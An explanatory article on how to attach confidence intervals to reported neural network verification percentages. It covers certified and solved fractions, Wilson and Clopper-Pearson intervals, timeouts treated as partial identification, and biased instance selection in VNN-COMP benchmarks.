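# Statistical uncertainty and sample size in reported neural network verification results

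## What a verifier reports and what its percentage estimates

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on a whole set of inputs, whereas ordinary testing tries inputs one by one. A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs. Researchers have posed verification problems about image classifiers, aircraft collision avoidance, power grids and medical chatbots. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, has run verifiers on shared problem sets since 2020.

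A paper in this field usually reports its results as a percentage. For example, a verifier might prove the property for 62 of 100 test images, or 62%. Each proof is exact unless the verifier has a bug, but the 62% is a measurement on 100 images, and authors rarely say how uncertain it is. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) surveyed 11 papers that report gains in robustness and found that none gave a confidence interval.

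### Local robustness and its verdicts

In its general form, which *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) sets out, a verification problem pairs a condition on the input with a condition on the output. The verifier has to show that every input meeting the first condition leads to an output meeting the second. For image classifiers the usual case is local robustness: no small change to a given image may alter its label. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, write it as

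$$\forall x' \text{ with } \|x' - x_0\|_\infty \le \epsilon: \quad \arg\max_j f(x')_j = y_0$$

Here $x_0$ is the image, $y_0$ its correct label and $f(x')_j$ the network's score for class $j$. The norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single input value, and the radius $\epsilon$ caps it. A common choice for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, is $\epsilon = 2/255$, which means each of an image's 3,072 values can change by up to two of 255 brightness steps. Even if only whole steps counted, there would be more than $10^{2147}$ images to check, too many to settle the question by testing.

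Le and Cao's formula differs only in requiring the network to keep the answer it gave for the original image, even if that answer was wrong. A network that gives the same wrong answer for an image and all its perturbed versions is robust on that image under their definition but not under the other, so the same network can have two different percentages.

A verifier checks the property using the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the score of a wrong one. If the smallest margin over all allowed images and all wrong classes is positive, the network is robust at $x_0$. Finding that minimum exactly is NP-hard, and the running time of exact methods can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Verifiers therefore compute a lower bound on the margin, which takes much less computation. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026),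 the method that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation, which replaces each input value with a range and propagates the ranges through the network layer by layer. A positive lower bound proves robustness, but a negative one is inconclusive because the bound may be loose, and an incomplete verifier stops at that point.

A complete verifier would settle every instance given unlimited time and exact arithmetic. Most use branch and bound, which *FocusBranch* (2026) describes step by step. The program computes a lower bound on the margin for the whole problem. If the bound is positive, the problem is safe. Otherwise, the program splits the problem into subproblems, for example by fixing whether a particular neuron is active, and bounds each in turn. The original problem is safe if every subproblem is safe. If the program finds a counterexample (an allowed image that the network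 gets wrong), it stops.

The splitting can go on for days, so experimenters set a time limit per instance. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, define an instance as a network, a property and a time limit. The verdict is verified (the property holds), falsified (there is a counterexample) or unresolved. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) codes these as 1, −1 and 0. According to the survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a method can rarely be sound (never "proving" something false), complete and fast all at once, and in practice one of these must be sacrificed. With a time limit, even a complete verifier loses some completeness. The same image and network with limits of 100 and 1,000 seconds make two different instances, and the verdicts may differ.

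The 2026 competition gives an idea of how much branching search contributes. One entrant, SuperSimple, is a deliberately plain program that first attacks the network to find a counterexample and then tries incomplete bounds, with no branching. It settled 1,551 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164. Most of the difference was in proofs, of which SuperSimple found 544 and the winner 1,982. Their counterexample counts were closer, at 1,007 and 1,182. A verifier's percentage therefore depends heavily on how many of the listed properties are false.

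A verifier's verdict can also be wrong because of faults in its code or arithmetic. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) constructed instances whose correct answers they knew in advance, and used them to expose numeric tolerance problems and an implementation bug in popular verifiers. Such errors are separate from the sampling error that comes from the choice of images.

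### Certificates that rest on sampling

Some certificates, though, are statistical from the start. In randomized smoothing, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, formulated it, one replaces the network $f$ by a smoothed classifier. Its answer at $x$ is the class that $f$ returns most often when one adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to $x$. If the top class has probability $p_A$ under the noise and the runner-up $p_B$, the answer stays the same for every perturbation of Euclidean length below

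$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The theorem is exact, but nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network. The usual procedure, which *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) summarises, runs the network on many noisy copies of the image and puts a lower confidence bound in place of $p_A$, at a chosen level $1-\alpha$. Each attempt at a certificate then has a chance of up to $\alpha$ of overstating the radius. At $\alpha = 0.001$, 500 images would yield at most half a faulty certificate on average. The number of copies matters too: if all of 1,000 copies get the same class, the bound at that level is still only 0.993, which limits $R$ to about $2.46\sigma$. When the bound is too weak to certify anything the procedure abstains, and *Robust Privacy*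 (2026) points out that leaving abstentions out of the report would overstate the guarantee.

Conformal methods give a weaker guarantee than smoothing certificates, because a correct smoothing certificate covers every perturbation within the radius, while a correct conformal guarantee still allows exceptions. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, draw random perturbations, compute a score for each that measures how far the output strays, and use one of the highest scores as a threshold. They can then guarantee, with a stated confidence, that a new perturbation from the same distribution stays under the threshold with at least a stated probability. If the threshold is the largest of 500 scores, one can be 99.3% confident that at least 99% of perturbations fall below it. The other 1% may include the image an attacker would choose.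 Two entrants in VNN-COMP 2026, NNV and n2v, offer a conformal mode alongside their deterministic ones, so a "verified" result from either may carry only this probabilistic guarantee.

### Certified fraction and solved fraction

From the same list of verdicts one can compute two quite different percentages. The certified fraction (also called certified or verified accuracy) is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. The solved fraction is the share of instances with a correct verdict of either kind, verified or falsified. Ten invented images show the difference:

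| Images | Network on the original image | Verdict | Certified | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | correct | verified | yes | yes |
| 6 and 7 | correct | falsified | no | yes |
| 8 and 9 | correct | unresolved | no | no |
| 10 | wrong | falsified (the original image is already a counterexample) | no | yes |

The certified fraction is 5 out of 10, or 50%, and the solved fraction 8 out of 10, or 80%. Suppose a faster verifier now finds counterexamples for images 8 and 9. The solved fraction rises to 100% and the certified fraction does not move. Or suppose someone retrains the network, and images 6 and 7 become provably robust: the certified fraction goes up to 70% while the solved fraction stays at 80%. The solved fraction is mainly a measure of the verifier. The certified fraction mixes the network's quality with the verifier's, because an unresolved image counts against the network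 even if it is in fact robust. (Dropping image 10 from the list beforehand, as a benchmark designer might, changes the figures again, to 56% and 78%.)

Unresolved instances leave uncertainty that statistical methods cannot remove. In the example, the network could be robust on anywhere from 50% to 70% of the images. Ladner and colleagues give figures for real networks, each checked on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images at $\epsilon = 2/255$ with a cutoff of 1,000 seconds. One network has a certified fraction of 66.04%, with 6.58% of instances unresolved. A wider version has a certified fraction of 60.28%, with 14.33% unresolved. The true robust fractions could therefore be as high as 72.62% and 74.61%, respectively. A stronger verifier could reverse the first network's lead of almost six points, and checking more images would not settle which network is more robust.

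### Why the lists are short

Runs over 10,000 images are rare because they take so much computing time. VNN-COMP limits the summed time limits of a benchmark, meaning a set of related instances, to six hours, so 100 instances get 3.6 minutes each on average and 200 get 1.8. Those who propose a benchmark decide how to divide the time. One on sentence classification has 1,080 instances of 20 seconds, while one on VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, has 18 instances of 20 minutes. The median across the 24 main-track benchmarks is 76 instances, and two of the benchmarks exceed the six-hour limit, according to the organisers' table.

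Running time also limits sample size in papers outside the competition. Kaulen and colleagues verified CIFAR-10 networks trained with MTL-IBP, a method meant to make proofs easier, and needed 47 seconds per instance on average. At that rate, all 10,000 test images would take about 131 hours, or five and a half days, for a single network. Much of the time goes into instances that never produce a verdict. In the competition organisers' runs over six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 instances (5%) hit the 1,000-second cutoff, which took about 832 hours. When Kaulen and colleagues shortened the cutoff from 1,000 seconds to 100, the verification time for their MTL-IBP networks at $\epsilon = 2/255$ fell from 1,311 hours to 208, and the comparison between training methods hardly changed. The certified fractions fall somewhat with a shorter cutoff, though, so authors who want the highest possible figure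 have a reason to keep a long cutoff and test fewer instances.

### Three readings of one percentage

A sound proof about one instance has no sampling error because it covers every image the instance allows, and its truth doesn't depend on which other images were tested. The percentage of instances proved has sampling error when someone uses it to draw a conclusion about other inputs. The size and source of that error depend on which conclusion they draw.

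In the narrowest reading, the percentage describes only this fixed list of instances. ACAS Xu, a long-standing benchmark on aircraft collision avoidance, consists of ten properties and 45 networks, which combine into 186 instances. If a verifier solves 180 of them, the result is a count that does not need to generalise to a wider population. A second run can still give a different result because of random choices in the search, rounding in floating-point arithmetic, or the speed of the machine when an instance finishes close to the time limit.

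More often the reader wants to know about all inputs of the same kind. The first 100 images of a test set then stand in for photographs the network has not yet processed, so it matters how many images were chosen and how. Even a whole test set is a sample in this sense, though a large one. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for tests of language models in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards institute NIST. They call performance on the fixed list of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they have to allow for the selection of the questions. NIST's *New Report* notes that some pairs of models in their data may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized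 accuracy.

Claims such as "this training method gives more robust networks" or "this verifier is faster" also apply to other networks and other problems. For these claims, testing 200 images on one network provides only one observation of a network. Le and Cao trained ten networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, changing only the training seed, and verified each on the same 100 test images. At one radius, the average certified fraction was 54.3%, with a standard deviation between networks of 28.9 percentage points. For a claim about verifiers in general, the sample is the set of benchmarks. In VNN-COMP, participants propose many of the benchmarks and vote on which ones enter the main track.

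The standard error is the standard deviation an estimate would show if the sampling were repeated many times. If many research groups each verified the network with a certified fraction of 66.04% on only 100 of the 10,000 images, drawn at random, their results would have a standard error of about 4.7 percentage points, and roughly 95 in 100 groups would report something between 57% and 75%. A real group sees only its own result and has to use it to estimate the true value. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that covers the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The 95% describes the method over many uses, since any particular interval either contains the true value or misses it.

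Both terms depend on what we imagine changing when the experiment is repeated. If only the images change, the interval accounts only for the choice of images. For one of Le and Cao's MNIST networks with a certified fraction near the average, an interval from 100 images would extend about ten percentage points either way, and the certified fraction of a network trained with another seed could easily fall outside it.

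## The confidence interval around a fraction from 100 or 200 instances

In the simplest case, researchers draw each instance independently and at random from all the inputs they care about. Many verification papers use instances chosen in other ways. A later section covers the consequences, and the formulas for those cases build on the ones below.

### The binomial standard error

Let $p$ be the share of all inputs on which the verifier would succeed, which can be a certified or a solved fraction. Draw one input at random and write $X = 1$ for a success and $X = 0$ for a failure. The mean of $X$ is $p$. Because $0^2 = 0$ and $1^2 = 1$, the mean of $X^2$ is also $p$, and the variance is

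$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = E[X^2] - E[X]^2 = p - p^2 = p(1-p)$$

Variances of independent draws add up, so the number of successes in $n$ draws has variance $np(1-p)$. Turning the number into a fraction means dividing by $n$, which divides the variance by $n^2$. The standard error is the square root of what remains:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This holds even if the verifier always returns the same verdict on a given image, because the images are chosen at random. It also holds if some images are much harder than others, since a random image is still a success with overall probability $p$.

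At $p = 0.6$, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points for 100 instances and 3.5 for 200. Doubling the number of instances reduces it by only 29%, and halving it takes four times as many instances. The product $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$, so the standard error for 100 independent instances is never above 5 points. For the same number of instances, the standard error is 3 points at $p = 0.9$ and 1 point at $p = 0.99$.

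### Three intervals for 60 out of 100

The textbook interval, named after the statistician Abraham Wald, relies on the central limit theorem. For large $n$ the observed fraction $\hat p$ roughly follows a normal distribution around $p$, and 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. Nobody knows $p$, so the Wald interval uses $\hat p$ in the standard error as well:

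$$\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

For 60 successes out of 100, the 95% normal-approximation interval runs from 50.4% to 69.6%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this kind of interval for language-model tests, which often have thousands of questions.

With a hundred or so instances, the Wald interval covers the true value less often than it should. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, computed its exact coverage, meaning the share of repeated samples whose interval contains the true value. At $n = 100$, the nominal 95% interval covers a true share of 10.6% in 95.2% of samples, but a true share of 10.7% in only 91.1%. Coverage jumps because the number of successes must be a whole number. Six successes out of 100 give an interval that ends at 10.65%, which includes 10.6% but not 10.7%, and about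 4% of samples have exactly six successes. By symmetry, the same jump occurs between 89.4% and 89.3%, which are plausible values for a good verifier.

A larger sample does not reliably fix this problem. For a true share of 20%, Brown and colleagues found better coverage at $n = 30$ (94.6%) than at $n = 98$ (92.8%). For a true share of 0.5%, coverage reaches 94.5% at $n = 591$ but drops to 79.2% at $n = 592$. Shares that small matter when estimating how often a verifier gives a wrong verdict. Textbooks usually add a condition, such as at least five expected successes and five expected failures, but Brown and colleagues showed that even in very large samples this condition allows coverage as low as 87.5%.

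Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulation to measure the average shortfall in coverage. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1, generated 200 datasets for each rate at several sample sizes, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% Wald interval contained it 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results thousands of times, also contained it too rarely.

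The Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927, repairs most of this with one change. It tests every candidate value of $p$ using the standard error that this candidate would imply, and keeps the candidates that lie within 1.96 of those standard errors of the observed fraction. Take 60 out of 100 again. If the true share were 50%, the standard error would be 5 points and the result would lie 2.0 standard errors away, slightly too far, so 50% is out. If the true share were 69%, the standard error would be 4.6 points and the result would lie 1.95 standard errors away, so 69% stays in. Finding the exact limits means solving $(\hat p - p)^2 = z^2 p(1-p)/n$ for $p$, which is a quadratic equation with the solutions

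$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}$$

The centre of the Wilson interval is slightly closer to 50% than $\hat p$ is, and its limits always stay between 0% and 100%. Adding two successes and two failures to the data and then applying the Wald formula gives a good approximation without software. For 60 out of 100, this means using 62 out of 104, which gives 50.2% to 69.0%, compared with 50.2% to 69.1% for the Wilson interval.

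The Wilson interval can have low coverage when the true rate is very close to 0% or 100%. Suppose a verifier would truly solve 99.83% of instances. It would fail at least once in about one in six samples of 100 instances. The Wilson interval for 99 successes out of 100 ends at 99.82%, so the interval from any sample with a failure misses the true value, and coverage is about 84%. Coverage fluctuates only mildly away from 0% and 100%. When at least five successes and five failures are expected, Brown and colleagues give 93.6% as the lowest coverage in large samples, compared with 87.0% for the Wald interval.

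Clopper and Pearson's interval, from 1934, does without the normal approximation. Its lower limit $p_L$ is the value at which a result as high as the observed one, or higher, would have a probability of only 2.5%. Its upper limit $p_U$ is the corresponding value for results as low as the observed one. If $x$ is the observed number of successes and $\alpha = 0.05$,

$$\sum_{k=x}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p_L^k(1-p_L)^{n-k} = \frac{\alpha}{2}, \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}p_U^k(1-p_U)^{n-k} = \frac{\alpha}{2}$$

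The interval's coverage is never below 95%, whatever the true share, but it is often well above 95%, which makes the interval longer than necessary. Brown and colleagues call the interval "wastefully conservative" and advise against it unless someone insists on the guarantee. A safety case might require it.

| Result | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 50.4–69.6% | 50.2–69.1% | 49.7–69.7% |
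| 120 of 200 | 53.2–66.8% | 53.1–66.5% | 52.9–66.8% |
| 99 of 100 | 97.0–101.0% | 94.6–99.8% | 94.6–99.97% |
| 100 of 100 | 100–100% | 96.3–100% | 96.4–100% |

In the first two rows the choice of method hardly matters, since the limits agree to within a percentage point. It could matter for a claim that the verifier succeeds on more than half of all inputs, because for 60 of 100 only the Clopper-Pearson interval includes 50%. The Wald method fails in the last two rows, giving an upper limit above 100% in one and an interval of zero width in the other.

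The Wilson interval is a sensible default for verification results. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson or a Bayesian interval. The Bayesian interval is the middle 95% of the Beta distribution obtained by treating all values of $p$ as equally likely at first, then updating on the results. For 60 successes out of 100, it is also 50.2% to 69.1%. For samples of up to 40, Brown and colleagues recommend either Wilson or a slightly different Bayesian interval. For larger samples, they prefer the method of adding successes and failures, mainly because it is simpler.

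All of these intervals require only the number of successes and the number of instances, so a reader can add one to a paper that gives none. Chandrahas (2026) did this with *evalci*, a software package for the purpose, for nine language models whose scores on a test of 14,042 questions were public only as overall percentages. The widely used Python library SciPy also computes the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals.

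### How the width depends on the number of instances

The next table gives Wilson intervals for a range of sample sizes and observed fractions.

| Instances | 50% observed | 60% observed | 90% observed | 99% observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36.6–63.4% | 46.2–72.4% | 78.6–95.7% | 89.5–99.6% (49 of 50) |
| 100 | 40.4–59.6% | 50.2–69.1% | 82.6–94.5% | 94.6–99.8% |
| 200 | 43.1–56.9% | 53.1–66.5% | 85.1–93.4% | 96.4–99.7% |
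| 500 | 45.6–54.4% | 55.6–64.2% | 87.1–92.3% | 97.7–99.6% |
| 1,000 | 46.9–53.1% | 56.9–63.0% | 88.0–91.7% | 98.2–99.5% |
| 10,000 | 49.0–51.0% | 59.0–61.0% | 89.4–90.6% | 98.8–99.2% |

Fifty instances cannot produce exactly 99%, so that cell uses 49 of 50, or 98%.

At 100 instances, a result near 60% is uncertain by about nine or ten percentage points either way, and at 200 by about seven. The decimal place in a reported "60.0%" for 100 images is therefore uninformative. Some competition benchmarks are even smaller. If a verifier solved nine of the 18 instances on VGGNet-16, the interval would run from 29% to 71%.

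Confidence intervals near 100% are narrower in percentage points, but they can be wide relative to the failure rate. With 99 of 100 instances solved, the interval for the true failure rate runs from 0.2% to 5.4%, a factor of about 30. The failure rate may matter more than the solved rate in a safety argument.

### When every instance succeeds

If the verifier proves the property for all 100 images, the estimated standard error is $\sqrt{1 \times 0/100} = 0$, and the Wald interval shrinks to the single point 100%. Bootstrapping gives the same result, because every resample contains only successes.

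Here the exact calculation is short. If the true share is $p$, the probability of 100 successes in a row is $p^{100}$. The Clopper-Pearson lower limit is the value at which this equals 2.5%:

$$p_L = 0.025^{1/100} \approx 0.964$$

So a verifier that would fail on 3.6% of all inputs still has a one-in-forty chance of a perfect score on 100 of them. For 200 out of 200, the lower limit rises to 98.2%. Since the upper limit is 100%, one can put the whole 5% error allowance on the lower side, which raises the limit for 100 out of 100 from 96.4% to 97.0%. An author who does this should say so, because the two-sided limit is the one that is directly comparable with other two-sided intervals.

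The same formula gives an upper limit on an error rate when nobody has found an error. In VNN-COMP 2026 the runner-up, Vibecheck, had 3,108 correct verdicts, and Ladner and colleagues list no incorrect ones for it. If those were independent random instances with known answers, the upper limit on its error rate would be $1 - 0.025^{1/3108}$, or about 0.12%. But the instances are not independent random draws, because they come from a few dozen benchmarks, and the organisers do not know the right answer to most of them in advance. They notice a wrong proof only if another program produces a valid counterexample. The 0.12% is therefore better read as a rough upper limit on the rate of errors that the competition would detect.

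### Verifying the whole test set

Someone who verifies 100 images from the CIFAR-10 test set may only want to estimate the percentage for all 10,000. The standard error above is slightly too large for that purpose. The same image cannot be drawn twice, so each success leaves slightly fewer successes for the remaining draws, and the sample percentage varies slightly less than it would if the draws were independent.

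The size of the effect follows from a simple observation. Let $N$ be the number of images in the test set and $c$ the covariance between two draws. Anyone who draws all $N$ images always gets the same total, so the variance of that total is zero: $Np(1-p) + N(N-1)c = 0$. This gives $c = -p(1-p)/(N-1)$. Using the same covariance for a sample of $n$ images leads to

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}\;\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

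The second square root is the finite-population correction. With $N = 10{,}000$ it is 0.995 for a sample of 100, 0.949 for 1,000 and 0.707 for 5,000. It makes almost no difference at the sample sizes common in verification papers. It reaches zero when the sample is the whole test set.

Usually, though, the claim is about images outside the test set, which makes the test set itself a sample. Verifying every test image would remove the error from checking only a subset, but not the error from the test set's own limited size. Suppose someone verifies 1,000 test images on the CIFAR-10 network for which Ladner and colleagues report a certified fraction of 66.04%. The result has a standard error of 1.42 points as an estimate for the full test set, and the full test set's fraction has a standard error of 0.47 points as an estimate for new images. The square root of the sum of their squares is 1.50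 points, which is what the original formula gives without the finite population correction.

When all 10,000 images are verified, the 1.42-point standard error from sampling the test set falls to zero, but the 0.47-point standard error from the test set itself being a sample remains. The test-set figure is then an exact count of 6,604 images. For new images of the same kind, the 95% interval is 66.04% plus or minus 0.93 points, or 65.1% to 67.0%. An author who applies the correction should state that the interval is about the test set, because a reader may well take it to be about new images.

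### Unresolved instances add a range of their own

The interval from 65.1% to 67.0% estimates only the share of new images for which α,β-CROWN would certify this network within 1,000 seconds. An estimate of how often the network is actually robust also has to allow for the timeouts.

The network classifies 83.54% of the test images correctly. Splitting the 10,000 images by outcome gives:

- 6,604 proved robust
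- 658 unresolved
- 1,092 classified correctly, but with a counterexample nearby
- 1,646 classified wrongly to begin with

The robust share of the test set is between 66.04% and 72.62%, depending on the 658 timeouts. This range assumes that all the timeouts were on correctly classified images, since a wrongly classified image is already a counterexample to robustness.

Statisticians and economists call this the problem of missing outcomes. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) sets out the most cautious approach, which is to assume nothing about the missing cases. The range of possible values is then exactly as wide as the missing share, here 6.58 points. A researcher can get a single number by assuming that the missing cases resemble the others, but has to defend that assumption.

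In verification, it would be hard to defend the assumption that timed-out instances resemble resolved ones. An instance times out because the program has found neither a proof nor a counterexample, which makes it unusual almost by definition. The assumption is also ambiguous. If the timeouts resemble all the resolved images, 70.7% of both the timeouts and the whole test set are robust. If they resemble only the correctly classified resolved images, 85.8% of the timeouts are robust and the overall figure is 71.7%. Both overall figures lie inside the range, and we cannot choose between them from the data.

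An interval for the robust share of new images has to allow for both the unresolved range and the sampling error. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, showed how to build one. Let $L$ be the proved share and $U$ the proved and unresolved shares together. Each is an ordinary fraction of $n$ images, with its own binomial standard error. The interval extends the range at both ends:

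$$\left[\,L - C \cdot SE_L,\;\; U + C \cdot SE_U\,\right]$$

One might expect $C$ to be 1.96, but that is more than necessary. The true share is a single number, and if the range is wide, that number can be close to only one of its ends. Suppose it is close to the upper end. The interval can then realistically miss it only by stopping too low, so the whole 5% error allowance can go to that side. The same holds at the lower end. The one-sided value 1.645 is therefore enough. If the range is very narrow, both ends are close to the true value and $C$ has to rise towards 1.96. Imbens and Manski cover everything in between by choosing the $C$ that solves

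$$\Phi\!\left(C + \frac{U-L}{\max(SE_L, SE_U)}\right) - \Phi(-C) = 0.95$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. With no unresolved instances at all, this gives back the Wald interval.

For the CIFAR-10 network, $SE_L$ is 0.474 points and $SE_U$ is 0.446. The range from $L$ to $U$ is 6.58 points, or about 14 standard errors, so $C$ is 1.645. The lower limit is $66.04 - 1.645 \times 0.474 = 65.3\%$ and the upper limit is $72.62 + 1.645 \times 0.446 = 73.4\%$. Using 1.96 at both ends gives a wider interval, 65.1% to 73.5%, which contains the entire range from $L$ to $U$, and not only the true share, in 95% of samples.

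The method depends on a technical condition. Stoye (2020), in *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters*, explains that the condition holds when the upper estimate can never fall below the lower one, as in most problems with missing data. It holds in verification because adding the unresolved instances to the proved ones cannot reduce the count.

The same calculation for all six networks that Ladner and colleagues verified, each on 10,000 images, looks like this:

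| Dataset, radius and network | Proved, with sampling error only | Possible robust share of the test set | 95% interval for the robust share of new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, CNN-7 | 66.04% ± 0.93 | 66.04–72.62% | 65.3–73.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wide CNN-7 | 60.28% ± 0.96 | 60.28–74.61% | 59.5–75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, CNN-7 | 35.49% ± 0.94 | 35.49–36.83% | 34.7–37.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, wide CNN-7 | 34.60% ± 0.93 | 34.60–35.92% | 33.8–36.7% |
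| TinyImageNet, 1/255, CNN-7 | 27.81% ± 0.88 | 27.81–30.17% | 27.1–30.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, wide CNN-7 | 28.35% ± 0.88 | 28.35–32.36% | 27.6–33.1% |

At the larger radius on CIFAR-10, timeouts are rare and sampling error accounts for more than half of the final interval's width. At the smaller radius, most of the width comes from timeouts. For the wide network at that radius, an interval based only on sampling error would be about two points wide, but the uncertainty about robustness is closer to sixteen points.

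Suppose a verifier runs on 100 images, proves 60 robust, falsifies 30 and leaves 10 unresolved. The possible robust share of the sample is 60% to 70%, and the formula for $C$ again gives about 1.65. Wilson limits are safer than Wald limits in a sample this small. With $z = 1.645$, the lower Wilson limit for 60 of 100 is 51.8% and the upper limit for 70 of 100 is 76.9%, and these are the ends of the interval for the robust share.

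Adding images narrows only the part of such an interval that comes from sampling. If the shares of the first network in the table stayed the same, its interval would be about 22 points wide with 100 images, 11 with 1,000 and 8 with 10,000. With a million images it would still be 6.7 points wide, because 6.58 points come from timeouts. Only a longer cutoff or a better verifier can reduce that part. At 100 images, sampling accounts for about 15 of the 22 points, so extra computing time is better used on more images. At 10,000, sampling accounts for only 1.5 of the 8 points, so the time is better used on the 658 instances that timed out.

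## When the instances are not a random or independent sample

The intervals so far assume that researchers drew the instances at random and independently of each other. In verification papers, researchers often take the first images in the file, drop the ones that are too easy, or use the same image many times. Some of these choices are harmless, but others change which quantity the percentage estimates or make the usual interval too narrow.

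### The first 100 images or a random draw

The first 100 test images are as good as a random sample if the file is in random order. If the CIFAR-10 file were sorted by class, the first 100 images would all show the same kind of object. MNIST has a milder version of this problem, since its creators warn that the first 5,000 test images are cleaner and easier than the last 5,000. A certified fraction from the first 100 therefore probably overstates the fraction for the whole test set, and a confidence interval does not account for this bias.

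Drawing instances at random with a published seed avoids the problem without extra work. Some VNN-COMP benchmarks already do this. For example, a benchmark on predicting how long aircraft components will last includes a script that takes any seed and generates new properties around randomly picked test inputs.

### Removing misclassified images

Researchers often exclude the images that the network misclassifies, since there is no robustness to prove for them. The reported percentage then describes only the correctly classified images. The CIFAR-10 network with a certified fraction of 66.04% classifies 83.54% of the test set correctly, so its certified fraction among correctly classified images is 79.1%.

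Removing misclassified images gives each network its own denominator, which can reverse a comparison. Suppose network A classifies 50% of all images correctly and is provably robust on 40% of all images, while network B classifies 90% correctly and is provably robust on 60%. After the misclassified images are removed, A scores 80% and B scores 67%.

To get back to the certified fraction, one multiplies by the network's accuracy, which takes little time to measure on the whole test set. This can even improve the estimate. If $a$ is the accuracy and $q$ the provably robust share of $n$ correctly classified images, the standard error of the certified fraction is

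$$SE = a\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

ignoring the small error in $a$. For the same network and 100 correctly classified images, this is 3.4 percentage points. A plain random draw needs about 120 images to include 100 correctly classified ones, and gives a standard error of 4.3 points for the same amount of verification.

Some benchmark designers keep only the images on which a network does best. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes a benchmark for outlining cars in photographs. For one of its networks, the proposers chose from 52 of 318 test images, on which the network had labelled 98.8% of the pixels correctly. Results on this benchmark are weak evidence about the network's behavior on the other 266 images.

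### Filtering by difficulty

Competition benchmarks often leave out easy instances because they do not help distinguish between verifiers. For the 2022 CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet image classification benchmarks, for example, the proposers dropped images that the network misclassified, images for which a standard attack found a counterexample, and images that CROWN could verify. CROWN is a fast incomplete method that many verifiers build on.

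*The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* reports that one CIFAR-100 network classified 54.57% of the test images correctly. The attack failed on 40.42% of all images, and CROWN verified 29.08%. The filter therefore left 11.34% of the test set, from which the proposers drew 24 images at random. The same calculation gives 8.34% for the TinyImageNet network.

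These shares can be used to estimate the certified fraction for the whole test set. Suppose a verifier proves 12 of the 24 CIFAR-100 images and would also prove everything CROWN proves. The estimate is $29.08 + 0.5 \times 11.34 = 34.75\%$, with a standard error of 1.2 points, compared with 9.7 points for 24 random images without the filter. The filter saves a lot of computing time here, but a reader benefits only by adding back the images it removed, because the raw 50% is a fraction of just the hardest ninth of the test set.

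The current version, which VNN-COMP has used since 2024, has 100 images for each of two CIFAR-100 networks and 200 for the TinyImageNet network. According to Ladner and colleagues, the proposers again removed the images that CROWN verifies, but this time they kept some with known counterexamples, around 18% of the list, to catch unsound verifiers.

The proposers chose the 18% figure. Among the test images that the 2022 network classified correctly and CROWN could not verify, the attack had found counterexamples for about 56%. A verifier that finds all the known counterexamples and settles half of the remaining instances would solve 59% of a list with 18% known counterexamples, but 78% of a list with 56%. The solved fraction on this benchmark therefore describes a mixture that the proposers put together for testing verifiers, and does not estimate any property of the test set.

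Other benchmarks set the difficulty through the perturbation radius. In OVAL21, a CIFAR-10 benchmark, each image has its own radius, chosen between the results of two searches, one for the largest radius at which an attack fails and one for the smallest at which a simple bound fails to prove robustness. The fraction of instances solved on OVAL21 therefore does not describe robustness at any particular radius.

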